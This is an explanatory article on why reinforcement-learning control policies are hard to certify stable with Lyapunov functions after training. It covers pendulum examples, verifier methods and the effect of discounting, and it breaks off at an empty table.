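# Why reinforcement learning policies resist Lyapunov certification after training

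## What does a Lyapunov certificate prove about a trained policy?

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a controlled system, as a map assigns a height to every point in a valley. If the number is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every time step, the system has to settle at the goal. Finding such a function therefore proves that the controller works, with no need to simulate every possible run. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* that controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which improves them through trial and error, generally lack this kind of proof however well they perform in tests. Proving stability after a controller has been trained is often difficult, partly because of what the proof requires.

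### The closed loop and its goal

Balancing a pendulum upright is a standard small example. A rod turns about a pivot at its lower end, a motor at the pivot applies a torque u, and the goal is for the rod to stand upright without moving. The state x consists of two numbers, the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, use the equation of motion

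dω/dt = (m g l sin θ + u − b ω) / (m l²),

with mass m = 0.15, length l = 0.5, friction b = 0.1 and gravity g = 9.81. The term with sin θ has the same sign as the tilt, so gravity makes any tilt grow unless the motor opposes it. Wu and colleagues update the state every 0.05 seconds. This turns the equation into a discrete-time model x+ = f(x, u), in which f takes the present state and torque and returns the next state.

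A policy π is a function, usually a neural network in this field, that maps the state to a control action. The model and policy together form the closed loop, x+ = f(x, π(x)), which gives each state exactly one successor. A state that the loop maps to itself is a fixed point. By convention the goal is at x = 0, and the theory assumes that this state is a fixed point. For the pendulum, this means that the policy outputs zero torque when the rod is upright and still. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) make this assumption in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, but a trained network is not guaranteed to satisfy it.

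*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the standard definitions. The goal is stable if for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that any trajectory starting within δ of the goal stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to it. It is unstable if it is not stable. Neither stability nor convergence implies the other. If a policy let the rod fall at the slightest tilt and then swung it through a full turn back to the top, the state would return to the goal every time, but the goal would not be stable because the rod would first move far away from it. The loop x+ = −x keeps every state at its initial distance from zero, so zero is stable, but no trajectory that starts elsewhere converges to it.

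These definitions apply to states near the goal but don't specify how near. The region of attraction is the set of all initial states from which the closed loop converges to the goal. In the pendulum that Long and colleagues use, gravity exerts a torque of up to 10 units and the motor can exert only 2. The motor can hold the rod still only within about 11.5 degrees of upright, and the policy has to swing the rod back and forth to build enough momentum to lift it from rest at the bottom. A good swing-up policy may have a region of attraction that fills almost the whole state space. But the region's exact boundary is hard to compute, so researchers usually look for a smaller set that is guaranteed to lie inside the region.

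### The Lyapunov conditions

A Lyapunov function for the closed loop is a continuous function V that satisfies three conditions:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state x;
- V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) at every state except the goal.

When V never increases but need not decrease, Bof and colleagues can prove stability but not convergence. The loop x+ = −x with V(x) = x² is an example, since V stays constant along every trajectory. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, compare V to energy, since a system that keeps losing energy eventually comes to rest. Mechanical energy cannot serve as V for balancing a pendulum upright, because the potential energy is highest at the goal position. Which other functions qualify depends on the policy.

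A one-dimensional case shows the whole method. Take the system x+ = x + u with the policy π(x) = −0.5x, so that the closed loop is x+ = 0.5x, and try V(x) = x². The first two conditions plainly hold. For the third,

V(x+) − V(x) = 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x²,

which is negative for every x except zero. From x = 8 the state runs through 4, 2 and 1 while V runs through 64, 16, 4 and 1. One line of algebra has dealt with infinitely many starting points.

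Other functions would also have worked. For example, V(x) = (4/3)x² falls by exactly x² at each step, and it equals the sum x² + (x/2)² + (x/4)² + … of the present and all future squared distances from the goal. Bof and colleagues extend this approach to every linear loop x+ = Ax by picking a positive definite matrix Q and solving AᵀPA − P = −Q for P. A positive definite solution exists exactly when all eigenvalues of A have absolute value below 1, and V(x) = xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function. This method therefore finds a Lyapunov function for any asymptotically stable linear system, but there is no equivalent equation to solve for neural policies.

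If V falls at every step, it must approach zero, even though a decreasing quantity can in general approach a positive limit, as the sequence 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, … approaches 1. Bof and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Along a trajectory V falls and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. Suppose c is positive. V is continuous and vanishes at the goal, so the trajectory must keep some minimum distance from the goal, and it remains in a closed, bounded shell around it. The drop V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) is positive and continuous on that shell, so it has a smallest value there, which is greater than zero. Once V is closer to c than this smallest drop, the next step takes it below c, which contradicts the choice of c. Hence c is zero, and the state converges to the goal, the only place where V is zero.

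The argument needs a continuous closed loop. A neural network with the usual activation functions provides one if the model is continuous too, but a policy that switches between a few preset torques does not.

### Which states the guarantee covers

A verifier is a program that proves a condition for every state in a bounded region, typically a box. If V decreases on every step that starts in the box, that does not imply that every state in the box converges. Suppose the box for the pendulum contains tilts of up to 0.5 radians and speeds of up to 2 radians per second, and the model computes the next tilt by adding speed times 0.05 seconds to the current one. A rod tilted by 0.49 radians and falling outward at 2 radians per second then moves to 0.59 radians, which is outside the box. V may have fallen during that step, but it may rise again outside the box, where the verifier has not checked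 it.

The convergence proof applies to every state in a sublevel set of V, the set of all states where V is at most some value ρ, provided the whole set lies inside the checked region. Because V falls at each step, a trajectory that starts in such a set stays in it and never reaches an unchecked state. For x+ = 0.5x and V(x) = x², the sublevel sets are the intervals from −√ρ to √ρ. For the pendulum with a quadratic V, they are ellipses around the upright position, and an ellipse that fits inside the box leaves out the corners. States in the corners may also converge, but the certificate does not prove that they do.

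In discrete time, a state can jump over the edge of a sublevel set. *SCORE* (2026) treats systems in continuous time, where a trajectory must cross the edge to leave, so it needs only the connected piece of the sublevel set that contains the goal. Wu and colleagues describe how jumps can cause a discrete-time certificate to fail. Suppose ρ is the smallest value of V on the border of the checked region, and the certified set contains the states inside that border with V below ρ. One step may land outside the region at a state where V is still below ρ, and from there V may increase and the trajectory may never return. They therefore also require every state in the set to have its successor in the checked region. The general proof by Bof and colleagues does not address this jump. The omission is harmless very close to the goal, because continuity keeps the successors of nearby states nearby,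 but a set of a given size needs the extra check.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same check to certify larger sets. It accepts the part of a sublevel set that lies in a box, even if the sublevel set extends beyond the box, provided that the next state stays in the box. Its example is the loop x+ = 0.9x in the plane, with V the squared distance from the origin and a box that runs from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. The largest sublevel set that fits in the box is a disc of area 3.14. But no state that starts in the box ever leaves the box, so the paper's condition certifies the full square, of area 4.

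### Average cost against a condition on every state

Reinforcement learning arrives at a policy without any of these inequalities. The learning algorithm runs the system from sampled starting states, in episodes of limited length, and adjusts the network's weights to lower the expected discounted cost

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + γ ℓ(x₁, u₁) + γ² ℓ(x₂, u₂) + …

The stage cost ℓ typically penalises distance from the goal and effort, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. (Many papers instead maximise a reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed.) During training, the policy often picks its actions partly at random so that the algorithm can compare alternatives. After training, as Long and colleagues note, the policy takes only its most likely action. The pendulum example in the documentation of Stable-Baselines3, a standard reinforcement learning library,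 runs its trained policy in this deterministic mode. A certificate for the closed loop x+ = f(x, π(x)) applies to this deterministic policy, although the cost during training came from the noisy one.

A policy can perform well on average and still fail from some starting states. Suppose a policy balances the pendulum from 9,999 of 10,000 starting states, with a penalty of 5 each, and drops it from the remaining one, with a penalty of 500. The average penalty is 5.05, and fixing the failure would lower it by about 1%. But a Lyapunov function's certified sublevel set cannot contain the failing state, because every trajectory that starts in such a set converges.

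Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, warn against inferring stability from the cumulative cost. They used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy to balance a pole on a cart, with the norm of the state as the cost. The policy could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, or apply no force. In the runs they plotted, the cart did not settle at its target position and the pole kept oscillating. Their own algorithm, which adds a Lyapunov condition to the training, stabilised the system with the same three choices of force. With only one simulated task and one baseline, the experiment cannot show how common the problem is, but it does show that training to minimise cost can produce a policy under which the system does not settle.

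Han and colleagues base the guarantee for their own method on a single inequality for the Lyapunov function's mean decrease over visited states, rather than on a decrease at every state. From this they derive mean-square stability, with a probability that grows with the number and length of the sampled runs. The derivation assumes, among other things, that the distribution of states converges over time.

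Testing many states one by one comes closer to verifying the Lyapunov condition but does not prove it. Long and colleagues tested trained pendulum policies at 10,000 sampled states against a relaxed decrease condition, which lets V rise for a few steps. Excluding a small ball around the goal, every sample passed. If the samples were independent, the result implies, at 95 per cent confidence, that violations fill less than about 0.03 per cent of the sampled region, but a certificate has to rule out violations entirely.

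### A proof about a model

Even a complete proof holds only for the function f used in it. Dai and colleagues approximated the dynamics of their robots with a neural network, so their certificates apply to that network. Wu and colleagues used a pendulum with a mass of 0.15, and a heavier pendulum would have a different f. Small errors in f may not invalidate a certificate. If the real one-dimensional loop multiplies the state by some number a instead of 0.5, V(x) = x² still falls for any a strictly between −1 and 1. However, an engineer has to work out this margin separately, and the proof doesn't cover sensor noise or delay unless the model includes it.

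### Certification after training

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the theory in his 1892 dissertation. It explains what a suitable V proves but gives no general method for finding one, and *Hyperlyve* (2026) notes that there is still no universal method for nonlinear systems. Engineers long relied on intuition and luck to find V by hand. Dawson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that general numerical methods had emerged in the preceding decade. Much recent work trains the controller and V together, so that the controller can change wherever V fails to decrease.

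Post hoc certification gives up that freedom. Training has ended, the policy's weights stay as they are, and only V remains to be found. Given the model f, the policy π and a closed, bounded region R around the goal, the task is to find a continuous V and a value ρ > 0 such that

- V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere in R;
- V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) at every state x in R with V(x) ≤ ρ, except the goal;
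- the successor of each of these states lies in R.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) certifies its own class of controllers after training. The method holds the controller's matrices fixed and solves a matrix inequality for the certificate, and the guarantee does not depend on which optimiser produced the weights. If no solution is found, the paper suggests returning to training with a penalty on violating the inequality, which is an option only for someone who is allowed to change the policy.

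Yang and colleagues also call their verification post hoc because it runs after training, but they had already trained the controller and V together to satisfy the inequality. An ordinary reinforcement learning policy is trained without V, so the search for V has to work with a closed loop that is already fixed.

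## How is a certificate searched for when the policy is fixed?

Most searches for a Lyapunov function alternate between two programs. A learner fits a candidate function V to a finite sample of states, and a verifier then searches the whole region for a state where V violates a Lyapunov condition. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to the sample and fits V again. Computer scientists call this procedure counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It succeeds when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

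Suppose the closed loop is

x₁+ = 0.5x₁ + x₂,  x₂+ = 0.5x₂,

and the learner may choose any function V(x) = p x₁² + x₂² with p > 0. It starts with p = 1. The verifier returns the state (0, 1), whose successor is (1, 0.5), because V rises there from 1 to 1.25. For a general p, a decrease at this state requires p + 0.25 < 1, so p has to be below 0.75. If the learner now tries p = 0.7, the verifier can return (2, 3), whose successor is (4, 1.5) and where V rises from 11.8 to 13.45. This state requires p < 0.5625, and every positive p below that value turns out to give a valid Lyapunov function. Two counterexamples were enough to find the whole range.

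### Choosing and fitting a candidate

The learner can only find functions in its candidate class. A quadratic V(x) = xᵀPx in n state variables has n(n + 1)/2 adjustable numbers, or 3 for the pendulum, and its sublevel sets are always ellipsoids. Higher-degree polynomials and neural networks allow other shapes but are harder to fit and verify.

The right class of functions can guarantee the first two Lyapunov conditions. A quadratic with a positive definite P is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. For a ReLU network, subtracting the network's value at the goal makes V zero there but doesn't ensure that it is positive nearby. Dai and colleagues point out that such a function is usually linear close to the goal, so it becomes negative on one side. They therefore add a term |Rx|₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Rx, which grows in every direction. Yang and colleagues also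 take the absolute value of the network's part, which makes V positive everywhere except at the goal, so only the decrease condition remains to be checked.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, fit a neural V by minimising a quantity that they call the empirical Lyapunov risk. They work in continuous time, where V needs a negative rate of change. With the change over one time step in its place, the risk for N sampled states is

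L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V(f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))) − V(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)²,

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of V. The first term penalises negative values of V, the second penalises increases, and the third penalises a nonzero value at the goal. A sampled state that satisfies the conditions adds nothing. Gradient descent changes θ to reduce the total. Chang and colleagues adjust the policy at the same time, whereas a learner with a fixed policy can change only θ.

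Every true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so do some functions that are not Lyapunov functions. A function V with zero risk may still rise between the samples, and the function that is zero everywhere also has zero risk. Chang and colleagues add a term to the risk that favors a V that grows with distance from the goal. They introduced it to enlarge the certified region, but it also steers the fit away from the zero function.

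### What the verifier does

Verifiers differ in which functions they accept and in how they cover infinitely many states.

**Satisfiability solvers over the reals** search for a counterexample by solving a logical formula. A solution is a state in the region, outside a small ball around the goal, at which V is not positive or does not decrease. Chang and colleagues use dReal, a solver that accepts functions such as sine and tanh. It divides the region into boxes and discards each box in which interval arithmetic rules out a solution. If no boxes remain, V satisfies the conditions everywhere in the region outside the ball. Otherwise, dReal returns a state that satisfies the formula to within a small tolerance δ. This state may not be a true counterexample, but the tolerance cannot produce a false proof.

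These solvers slow down sharply on harder problems. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, checking took about 760 times as long for a two-link robot with four state variables as for a pendulum with two, even though their controllers were almost always linear. For the robot and for a ducted fan with six state variables, they also had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

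**Mixed-integer programming** exploits the structure of ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron turns its input z into the output y = max(0, z). If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − l(1 − t), y ≤ ut, with t equal to 0 or 1,

describe the neuron exactly. Setting t = 1 forces y = z, and setting t = 0 forces y = 0. The verifier writes these constraints for every neuron and maximises V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) over the region. A negative maximum, with the goal itself left out, proves the decrease condition. Otherwise the maximising state is the worst counterexample. The solver avoids trying every combination of the t values by discarding groups of them, but the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron. The method also needs a piecewise-affine model, so an engineer would have to approximate the sine in the pendulum's equation first.

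**Sum-of-squares programming** proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in 2x² − 2xy + y² = x² + (x − y)². If the model and policy are polynomial, the method can look for a polynomial V such that V(x) and V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))), each minus a small multiple of the squared distance from the goal, are sums of squares. This search is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a positive semidefinite matrix. Its solution gives both V and the proof, so the method doesn't need sampled states. Adding polynomial terms to these conditions restricts the proof to a bounded region.

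A neural policy is generally not a polynomial, so sum-of-squares programming needs a polynomial approximation of it and a bound on the approximation error. The matrices also grow fast. With six state variables, a V of degree 4 and dynamics of degree 3, V(f(x, π(x))) has degree 12, and the standard matrix for it has 924 rows. When Chang and colleagues compared their method with sum-of-squares programming, the polynomial V passed dReal's complete check only for the pendulum. A failed sum-of-squares search is weak evidence that no Lyapunov function exists, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. Chang and colleagues also cite work showing that some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

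**Bound propagation with branching** avoids solving the exact problem. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Yang and colleagues used. Let F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) be the decrease in V over one step. The verifier breaks F into elementary operations and encloses each nonlinear one between two straight lines. It combines these lines, working from the output back to the state, into a linear function that lies below F throughout a box of states. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner and takes almost no computation to find. If this minimum is positive, V decreases everywhere in the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

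Splitting helps because the lines fit better on a short interval. For a ReLU neuron with inputs from −1 to 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at z = 0, where the neuron's output is 0. If a split separates the negative inputs from the positive ones, the neuron is linear on both parts, so the error disappears. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes another way to branch, in which the verifier fixes a neuron as active or inactive without dividing the set of states.

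α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues argue that it therefore scales better than satisfiability, mixed-integer and semidefinite solvers, which make little use of such hardware. But dividing the state space becomes expensive in high dimensions. Ten intervals per variable make 100 boxes for a pendulum and a trillion for a quadrotor with twelve state variables, although a verifier need not divide every part of the region so finely. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still calls verification the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions. It uses bounds on second derivatives to reduce the number of boxes, at the price of more computation for each one.

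α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input, whereas a certificate concerns a sublevel set. Li and colleagues therefore ask it to prove a combined statement for every state in a box: either V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls and the successor stays in the box. Yang and colleagues repeat the check for different values of ρ to find the largest one that passes.

### What changes when the policy is fixed

With a fixed policy, every sampled state x has one known successor x+. For a quadratic candidate, the change in V is

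V(x+) − V(x) = x+ᵀPx+ − xᵀPx = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (x+ᵢx+ⱼ − xᵢxⱼ).

The numbers in brackets are known, so the decrease condition at x is a linear inequality in the entries of P. This holds however complicated the policy network is, because the inequality depends only on the network's output at x. If two matrices satisfy the inequality at every state, so does their average, which means the valid matrices form a convex set. The same argument works for any V that is a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance, such as a polynomial, but not for a neural V, whose weights enter through nonlinear activations.

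Convexity allows the learner to prove that a class contains no certificate. Consider the loop

x₁+ = 1.2x₁ + x₂,  x₂+ = −0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂,

and the class V(x) = p x₁² + q x₂² with p and q positive. From the state (1, 0) the loop moves to (1.2, −0.8), and V changes from p to 1.44p + 0.64q. This is an increase for all positive p and q, so a single state rules out the whole class. In a larger class it may take many states, no one of which is decisive, but a convex solver can detect that their inequalities contradict each other. The loop in this example is nevertheless asymptotically stable. Both of its eigenvalues have absolute value 0.45, so a quadratic with a term in x₁x₂ will work.

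The proof of infeasibility also depends on the region. The linear inequalities require V to decrease at every sampled state in a region fixed in advance. If they contradict each other, no V in the class decreases throughout that region, but the same class may contain a certificate for a smaller one. If V has to decrease only where V(x) ≤ ρ, then at each sample it must either decrease or exceed ρ, so the set of valid parameters need not be convex.

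Joint search treats both the policy's weights and the certificate's parameters as unknowns. The successor x+ then depends on the policy's weights, so V(x+) contains products of the two sets of unknowns. The certificate search in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* likewise becomes nonconvex when the controller's matrices are unknown. If a learner gets stuck on a nonconvex problem, that doesn't prove that the class being searched contains no solution. Chang and colleagues found it hard to learn good controllers from random starting weights, so they began with a linear controller designed for the system near its goal.

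Joint search, which trains the policy and the Lyapunov function V together, can repair the policy. When the mixed-integer verifier of Dai and colleagues finds a state where V increases, training can change V or the action the policy takes there. Post hoc certification can change only V because the policy is fixed.

### A cutting-plane search for a fixed policy

In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) used this convexity to search for a certificate for a piecewise-affine model with a fixed ReLU policy. The search starts with all symmetric matrices P whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. This range loses no generality because multiplying V by a positive constant does not affect its validity. Each counterexample adds a linear inequality that removes part of this set, including the matrix that just failed.

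The learner always tries a matrix near the middle of what remains, called the analytic centre. To find it, the learner minimises

−Σᵢ log(V(xᵢ) − V(xᵢ+)) − log det P − log det(I − P),

which becomes very large near any boundary of the set. A failed candidate in the middle removes a substantial part of the set, whereas one near the edge may remove only a sliver. In the first example of this section, the state (0, 1) left the values of p between 0 and 0.75. The middle value, 0.375, is already valid, while the earlier choice of 0.7 needed another counterexample.

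If the set of valid matrices contains a ball of radius r, the search ends after at most O(n³/r²) verifier calls, where n is the number of state variables. Chen and colleagues give no such bound for the case where there are no valid matrices. The search may then collect samples that no matrix can satisfy together, which proves that no valid matrix exists, or it may keep adding samples indefinitely.

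The method was tested on two systems with two state variables each, using ReLU policies with 30 and 40 hidden neurons. For the smaller policy, the search found a quadratic V after 10 iterations and 9.8 seconds of solver time, but only after the region was shrunk to 0.89 of its original scale. Searching a richer class, in which V is a quadratic function of the current and next states together, succeeded on the full region. This took only 5 iterations but 51 seconds, partly because the verifier had to encode two steps of the closed loop. The second system showed a similar pattern.

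The experiments show that the search works on small networks, but they did not involve reinforcement learning. Both policies had learned to imitate model predictive control, which computes each action by optimising over a short future horizon. Chen and colleagues also changed the bias of each policy's output layer after training so that π(0) = 0. Strict post hoc certification does not allow even this change.

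### Why verification is hardest at the goal

V and its decrease shrink to zero at the goal. In the one-dimensional example x+ = 0.5x with V(x) = x², the decrease of 0.75x² is 0.75 at x = 1 but only 0.00000075 at x = 0.001. A verifier can prove the decrease in a box only if the error in its bounds is smaller than the true decrease. In a box that contains the goal, the smallest decrease is zero, so no lower bound can be positive. Splitting the box doesn't solve this, because one of the new boxes always contains the goal.

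Boxes close to the goal are also hard to verify. Suppose a verifier bounds V(x) and V(0.5x) separately on the interval from r to r + w. The lower bound on V(x) is r², and the upper bound on V(0.5x) is 0.25(r + w)². The first exceeds the second only when w < r, so each box must be narrower than its distance from the goal. Covering every state down to the goal would take infinitely many boxes.

A policy that converges slowly needs smaller boxes, and therefore more of them. For x+ = 0.99x, the same calculation requires w < r/99, so covering the stretch from 0.5 to 1 takes 69 boxes, compared with 2 for x+ = 0.5x. With several state variables, the counts for each variable multiply. The lines used in bound propagation account for both terms depending on the same x, so they give tighter bounds, but some error usually remains.

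Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule of α,β-CROWN so that it tends to split at the goal, where the bounds need to be tightest. Another common remedy is to leave out a small neighbourhood of the goal. Chang and colleagues exclude a ball of radius 0.2 for the pendulum in their final check, so that check leaves open what happens inside the ball. Li and colleagues also show a version with a tolerance, in which the verifier has to prove

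V(x+) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 0.000001.

This guarantees a decrease only where V is at least 0.00001.

Chen and colleagues close the gap with a separate calculation. The closed loop is exactly linear in the piece that contains the goal, provided the goal is not on a boundary between pieces. They exclude a square inside this piece and compute the eigenvalues of the linear map there. For the smaller policy, the square extends 0.0172 from the goal in each coordinate and the eigenvalues have absolute value 0.54, so the goal is asymptotically stable. The quadratic V also decreases inside the square. Since the map is linear there, a decrease everywhere on the square's edge implies a decrease everywhere between the edge and the goal.

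The verifier's final result for this policy indicates the precision required. The smallest decrease in V over all states outside the square was about 0.0000007, at a state on the square's edge. V is only about 0.000056 there, so the decrease is 1.3 per cent of its value.

Dai and colleagues do not need to exclude a neighbourhood of the goal, because their model, policy and V are all piecewise affine and the mixed-integer encoding is exact. Their verifier maximises the violation of each condition over the whole region, and a maximum of exactly zero, reached at the goal, counts as a proof.

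### How the search can end

The search can end with one of several results, and they differ in how much they establish.

- **Proof.** The verifier confirms the conditions for a particular V. The guarantee covers the certified sublevel set, with any excluded neighbourhood of the goal left to a separate argument.
- **Counterexample.** The verifier finds a state at which V fails. This rules out one candidate, and the learner normally continues. If the solver works with a tolerance, evaluating V at the state and its successor shows whether the violation is real.
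- **Infeasibility within the class.** The inequalities at the sampled states contradict each other. No function in the class can then satisfy the conditions throughout the region, although the controller may still be stable.
- **Timeout.** The verifier runs out of time or memory with some boxes undecided. α,β-CROWN then returns "unknown", and the candidate may be valid or invalid.

Gradient descent on a neural V can also stop reducing the risk while some samples still violate the conditions. This does not rule out the class, as a contradiction among linear inequalities would, because different initial weights might succeed. After a timeout, a longer run may resolve the undecided boxes if they lie away from the goal. If they cluster around it, further splitting may never finish, so the verifier must exclude a neighbourhood of the goal, which then needs a separate local proof.

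## Why does a discounted objective not require convergence to the goal?

Many reinforcement learning algorithms produce a candidate Lyapunov function as a by-product, because they estimate the policy's value function V(x). This is the discounted sum of all future costs from the state x, and it is usually small near the goal and large far from it. Whether V falls at every step depends partly on the discount factor γ. Discounting also allows a policy that never reaches the goal to have a finite cost, and such a policy can even be optimal.

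### The cost of never arriving

Suppose the system comes to rest beside the goal at step T and pays a constant residual cost ε at every step from then on. Measured from the start, these payments add up to

γ^T ε + γ^(T+1) ε + γ^(T+2) ε + … = γ^T ε / (1 − γ),

which is finite. Without discounting the sum grows forever, so a policy that stops short of the goal costs infinitely more than one that converges quickly.

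For the pendulum with the squared angle as its stage cost and γ = 0.99, a rod that rests 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) from upright incurs a cost of 0.0025 per step, for a discounted total of 0.25 from the moment it arrives. A rod that hangs straight down incurs π², or about 9.87, in a single step, which is almost 40 times the total for resting at the wrong angle forever. If the swing-up takes 60 steps, the offset adds only 0.14 to the discounted cost measured from the start, so removing it barely changes the total that training minimises.

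Discounting permits an offset but does not by itself create one. A policy that holds the rod exactly upright still avoids the 0.25 cost. An optimal policy leaves an offset only if removing it would add more to the discounted cost than it would subtract, which depends on the cost of the last small movement. Take the system x+ = x + u with stage cost x² + |u|. Moving the state from y to y − h, for a small h, adds h to the cost once and lowers every later stage cost by about 2yh, a total discounted reduction of about 2yhγ/(1 − γ). The move therefore lowers the total cost only while y is greater than (1 − γ)/(2γ). The optimal policy stops about 0.005 from zero for γ = 0.99 and about 0.056 from zero for γ = 0.9. If the stage cost is x² + u² instead, a small move adds only h², and the optimal policy converges to zero for every positive γ. The offsets seen in trained networks have other causes too,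 but their discounted cost is always finite.

The same trade-off can keep a system at a high-cost resting point far from a lower-cost one. Grüne and Krügel (2021) explain in *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* that without discounting, a long enough stay at the lower-cost point makes up for the cost of any journey there, provided the controller can reach it. With discounting, the total saving has an upper limit. If the journey costs more than this limit, staying put is optimal, so resting points with different costs can both attract optimal trajectories.

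The discounted cost can be finite even when the state grows without bound. For a linear loop x+ = Fx with a quadratic cost, *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the discounted cost is finite exactly when all eigenvalues of √γ F have absolute value below 1. Stability requires the eigenvalues of F itself to be below 1 in absolute value. With γ = 0.99, the state can therefore grow by up to 0.5 per cent per step at finite cost. A state that grows by 0.4 per cent per step becomes 54 times as large within 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds at the pendulum's time step. If the stage cost has an upper limit, as the squared angle does, every policy has a finite discounted cost. For example, leaving the rod at the bottom forever has a discounted cost of about 987.

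### When the value function falls

The value function of any fixed policy satisfies V(x) = ℓ + γV(x+), where ℓ is the cost of the current step. Solving for V(x+) and subtracting V(x) gives

V(x+) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ] / γ.

V therefore decreases from state x to the next state exactly when ℓ exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) derives this relation for every policy, optimal or not.

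The quantity (1 − γ)V(x) is a weighted average of the current cost and all future costs, since the weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. V falls when the current cost exceeds this average. For the rod that rests 0.05 radians from upright, the current cost and the average are both 0.0025, so V stays at 0.25. If the rod instead passes through upright at high speed, the squared angle is zero at that moment but positive afterwards, so V rises.

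Without discounting, the relation becomes V(x+) − V(x) = −ℓ. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) uses this to show that the undiscounted value function is a Lyapunov function under additional conditions on the cost. The value function must be finite, and the stage cost must be positive away from the goal.

Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, give a sufficient condition for discounted problems. Suppose that some constant C satisfies

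V(x) ≤ Cℓ at every state, with C < 1/(1 − γ).

Then ℓ is at least V(x)/C, which is greater than (1 − γ)V(x) everywhere except at the goal, so V falls. Each step multiplies V by at most (C − 1)/(Cγ), which is below 1, so V shrinks at least geometrically. The discounted total V(x) can be up to 100 times the present step's ℓ for γ = 0.99, and up to 10 times for γ = 0.9.

The constant C depends on how quickly a controller can bring the cost down. Suppose that from every starting state some controller can keep the stage cost after k steps below Kσᵏ times the lowest possible stage cost at the start, with σ below 1. The optimal policy costs no more than this controller, so C = K/(1 − γσ) works, and the condition holds if

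γ > (K − 1)/(K − σ).

If the cost can fall from the first step, K is 1 and any positive γ is large enough. If the cost first rises to as much as four times its initial value and then shrinks by 5 per cent per step, K is 4, σ is 0.95 and γ has to exceed 0.984. The discount factor therefore has to be closer to 1 when the cost must rise before it falls, as can happen when a weak motor swings up a pendulum.

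The stricter version of the condition compares V(x) with the lowest stage cost ℓ of any action at x, so one can check it without knowing the optimal policy. The weaker version compares V(x) with the stage cost of the action the policy takes. Gaitsgory and colleagues call the weaker version almost necessary for V to be a Lyapunov function, because V does not fall at a state where ℓ is at most (1 − γ)V(x).

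Both versions were tested on a linear system with two state variables, which is unstable without control because both of its eigenvalues are 2. The strict version certifies stability for γ above about 0.846 and the weaker one for γ above about 0.334, while the optimal closed loop remains stable down to about 0.311. At γ = 0.334, the closed-loop eigenvalues have absolute value 0.949, so the loop is asymptotically stable. But the value function V rises by 0.0027 from at least one state, so it is not a Lyapunov function. In this example, that happens only in a narrow range of discount factors.

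### An optimal policy that lets the state grow

*Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) studies when discounted optimal control stabilises a system. One of its examples, which Long and colleagues reproduce, is the scalar system x+ = 2x + u with stage cost x² + u². The state doubles at every step unless the controller acts.

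The optimal value function has the form V(x) = px². The optimal action minimises x² + u² + γp(2x + u)², so

u = −2γp x/(1 + γp), which gives x+ = 2x/(1 + γp).

Substituting this action into the equation for V shows that p is the positive solution of γp² − (5γ − 1)p − 1 = 0. The loop is stable when γp > 1, which holds exactly when γ > 1/3.

At γ = 0.2, the solution is p = 2.24, and the optimal policy multiplies the state by 1.38 at each step. After ten steps, the state is 25 times as large as at the start. The quadratic cost grows by a factor of 1.91 per step, but discounting multiplies it by a further 0.2 each step, so each discounted cost is 0.38 times the one before. The total discounted cost from x = 1 is 2.24. The table compares this policy with three others, all with γ = 0.2 and a start at x = 1.

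| Action | State multiplier per step | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
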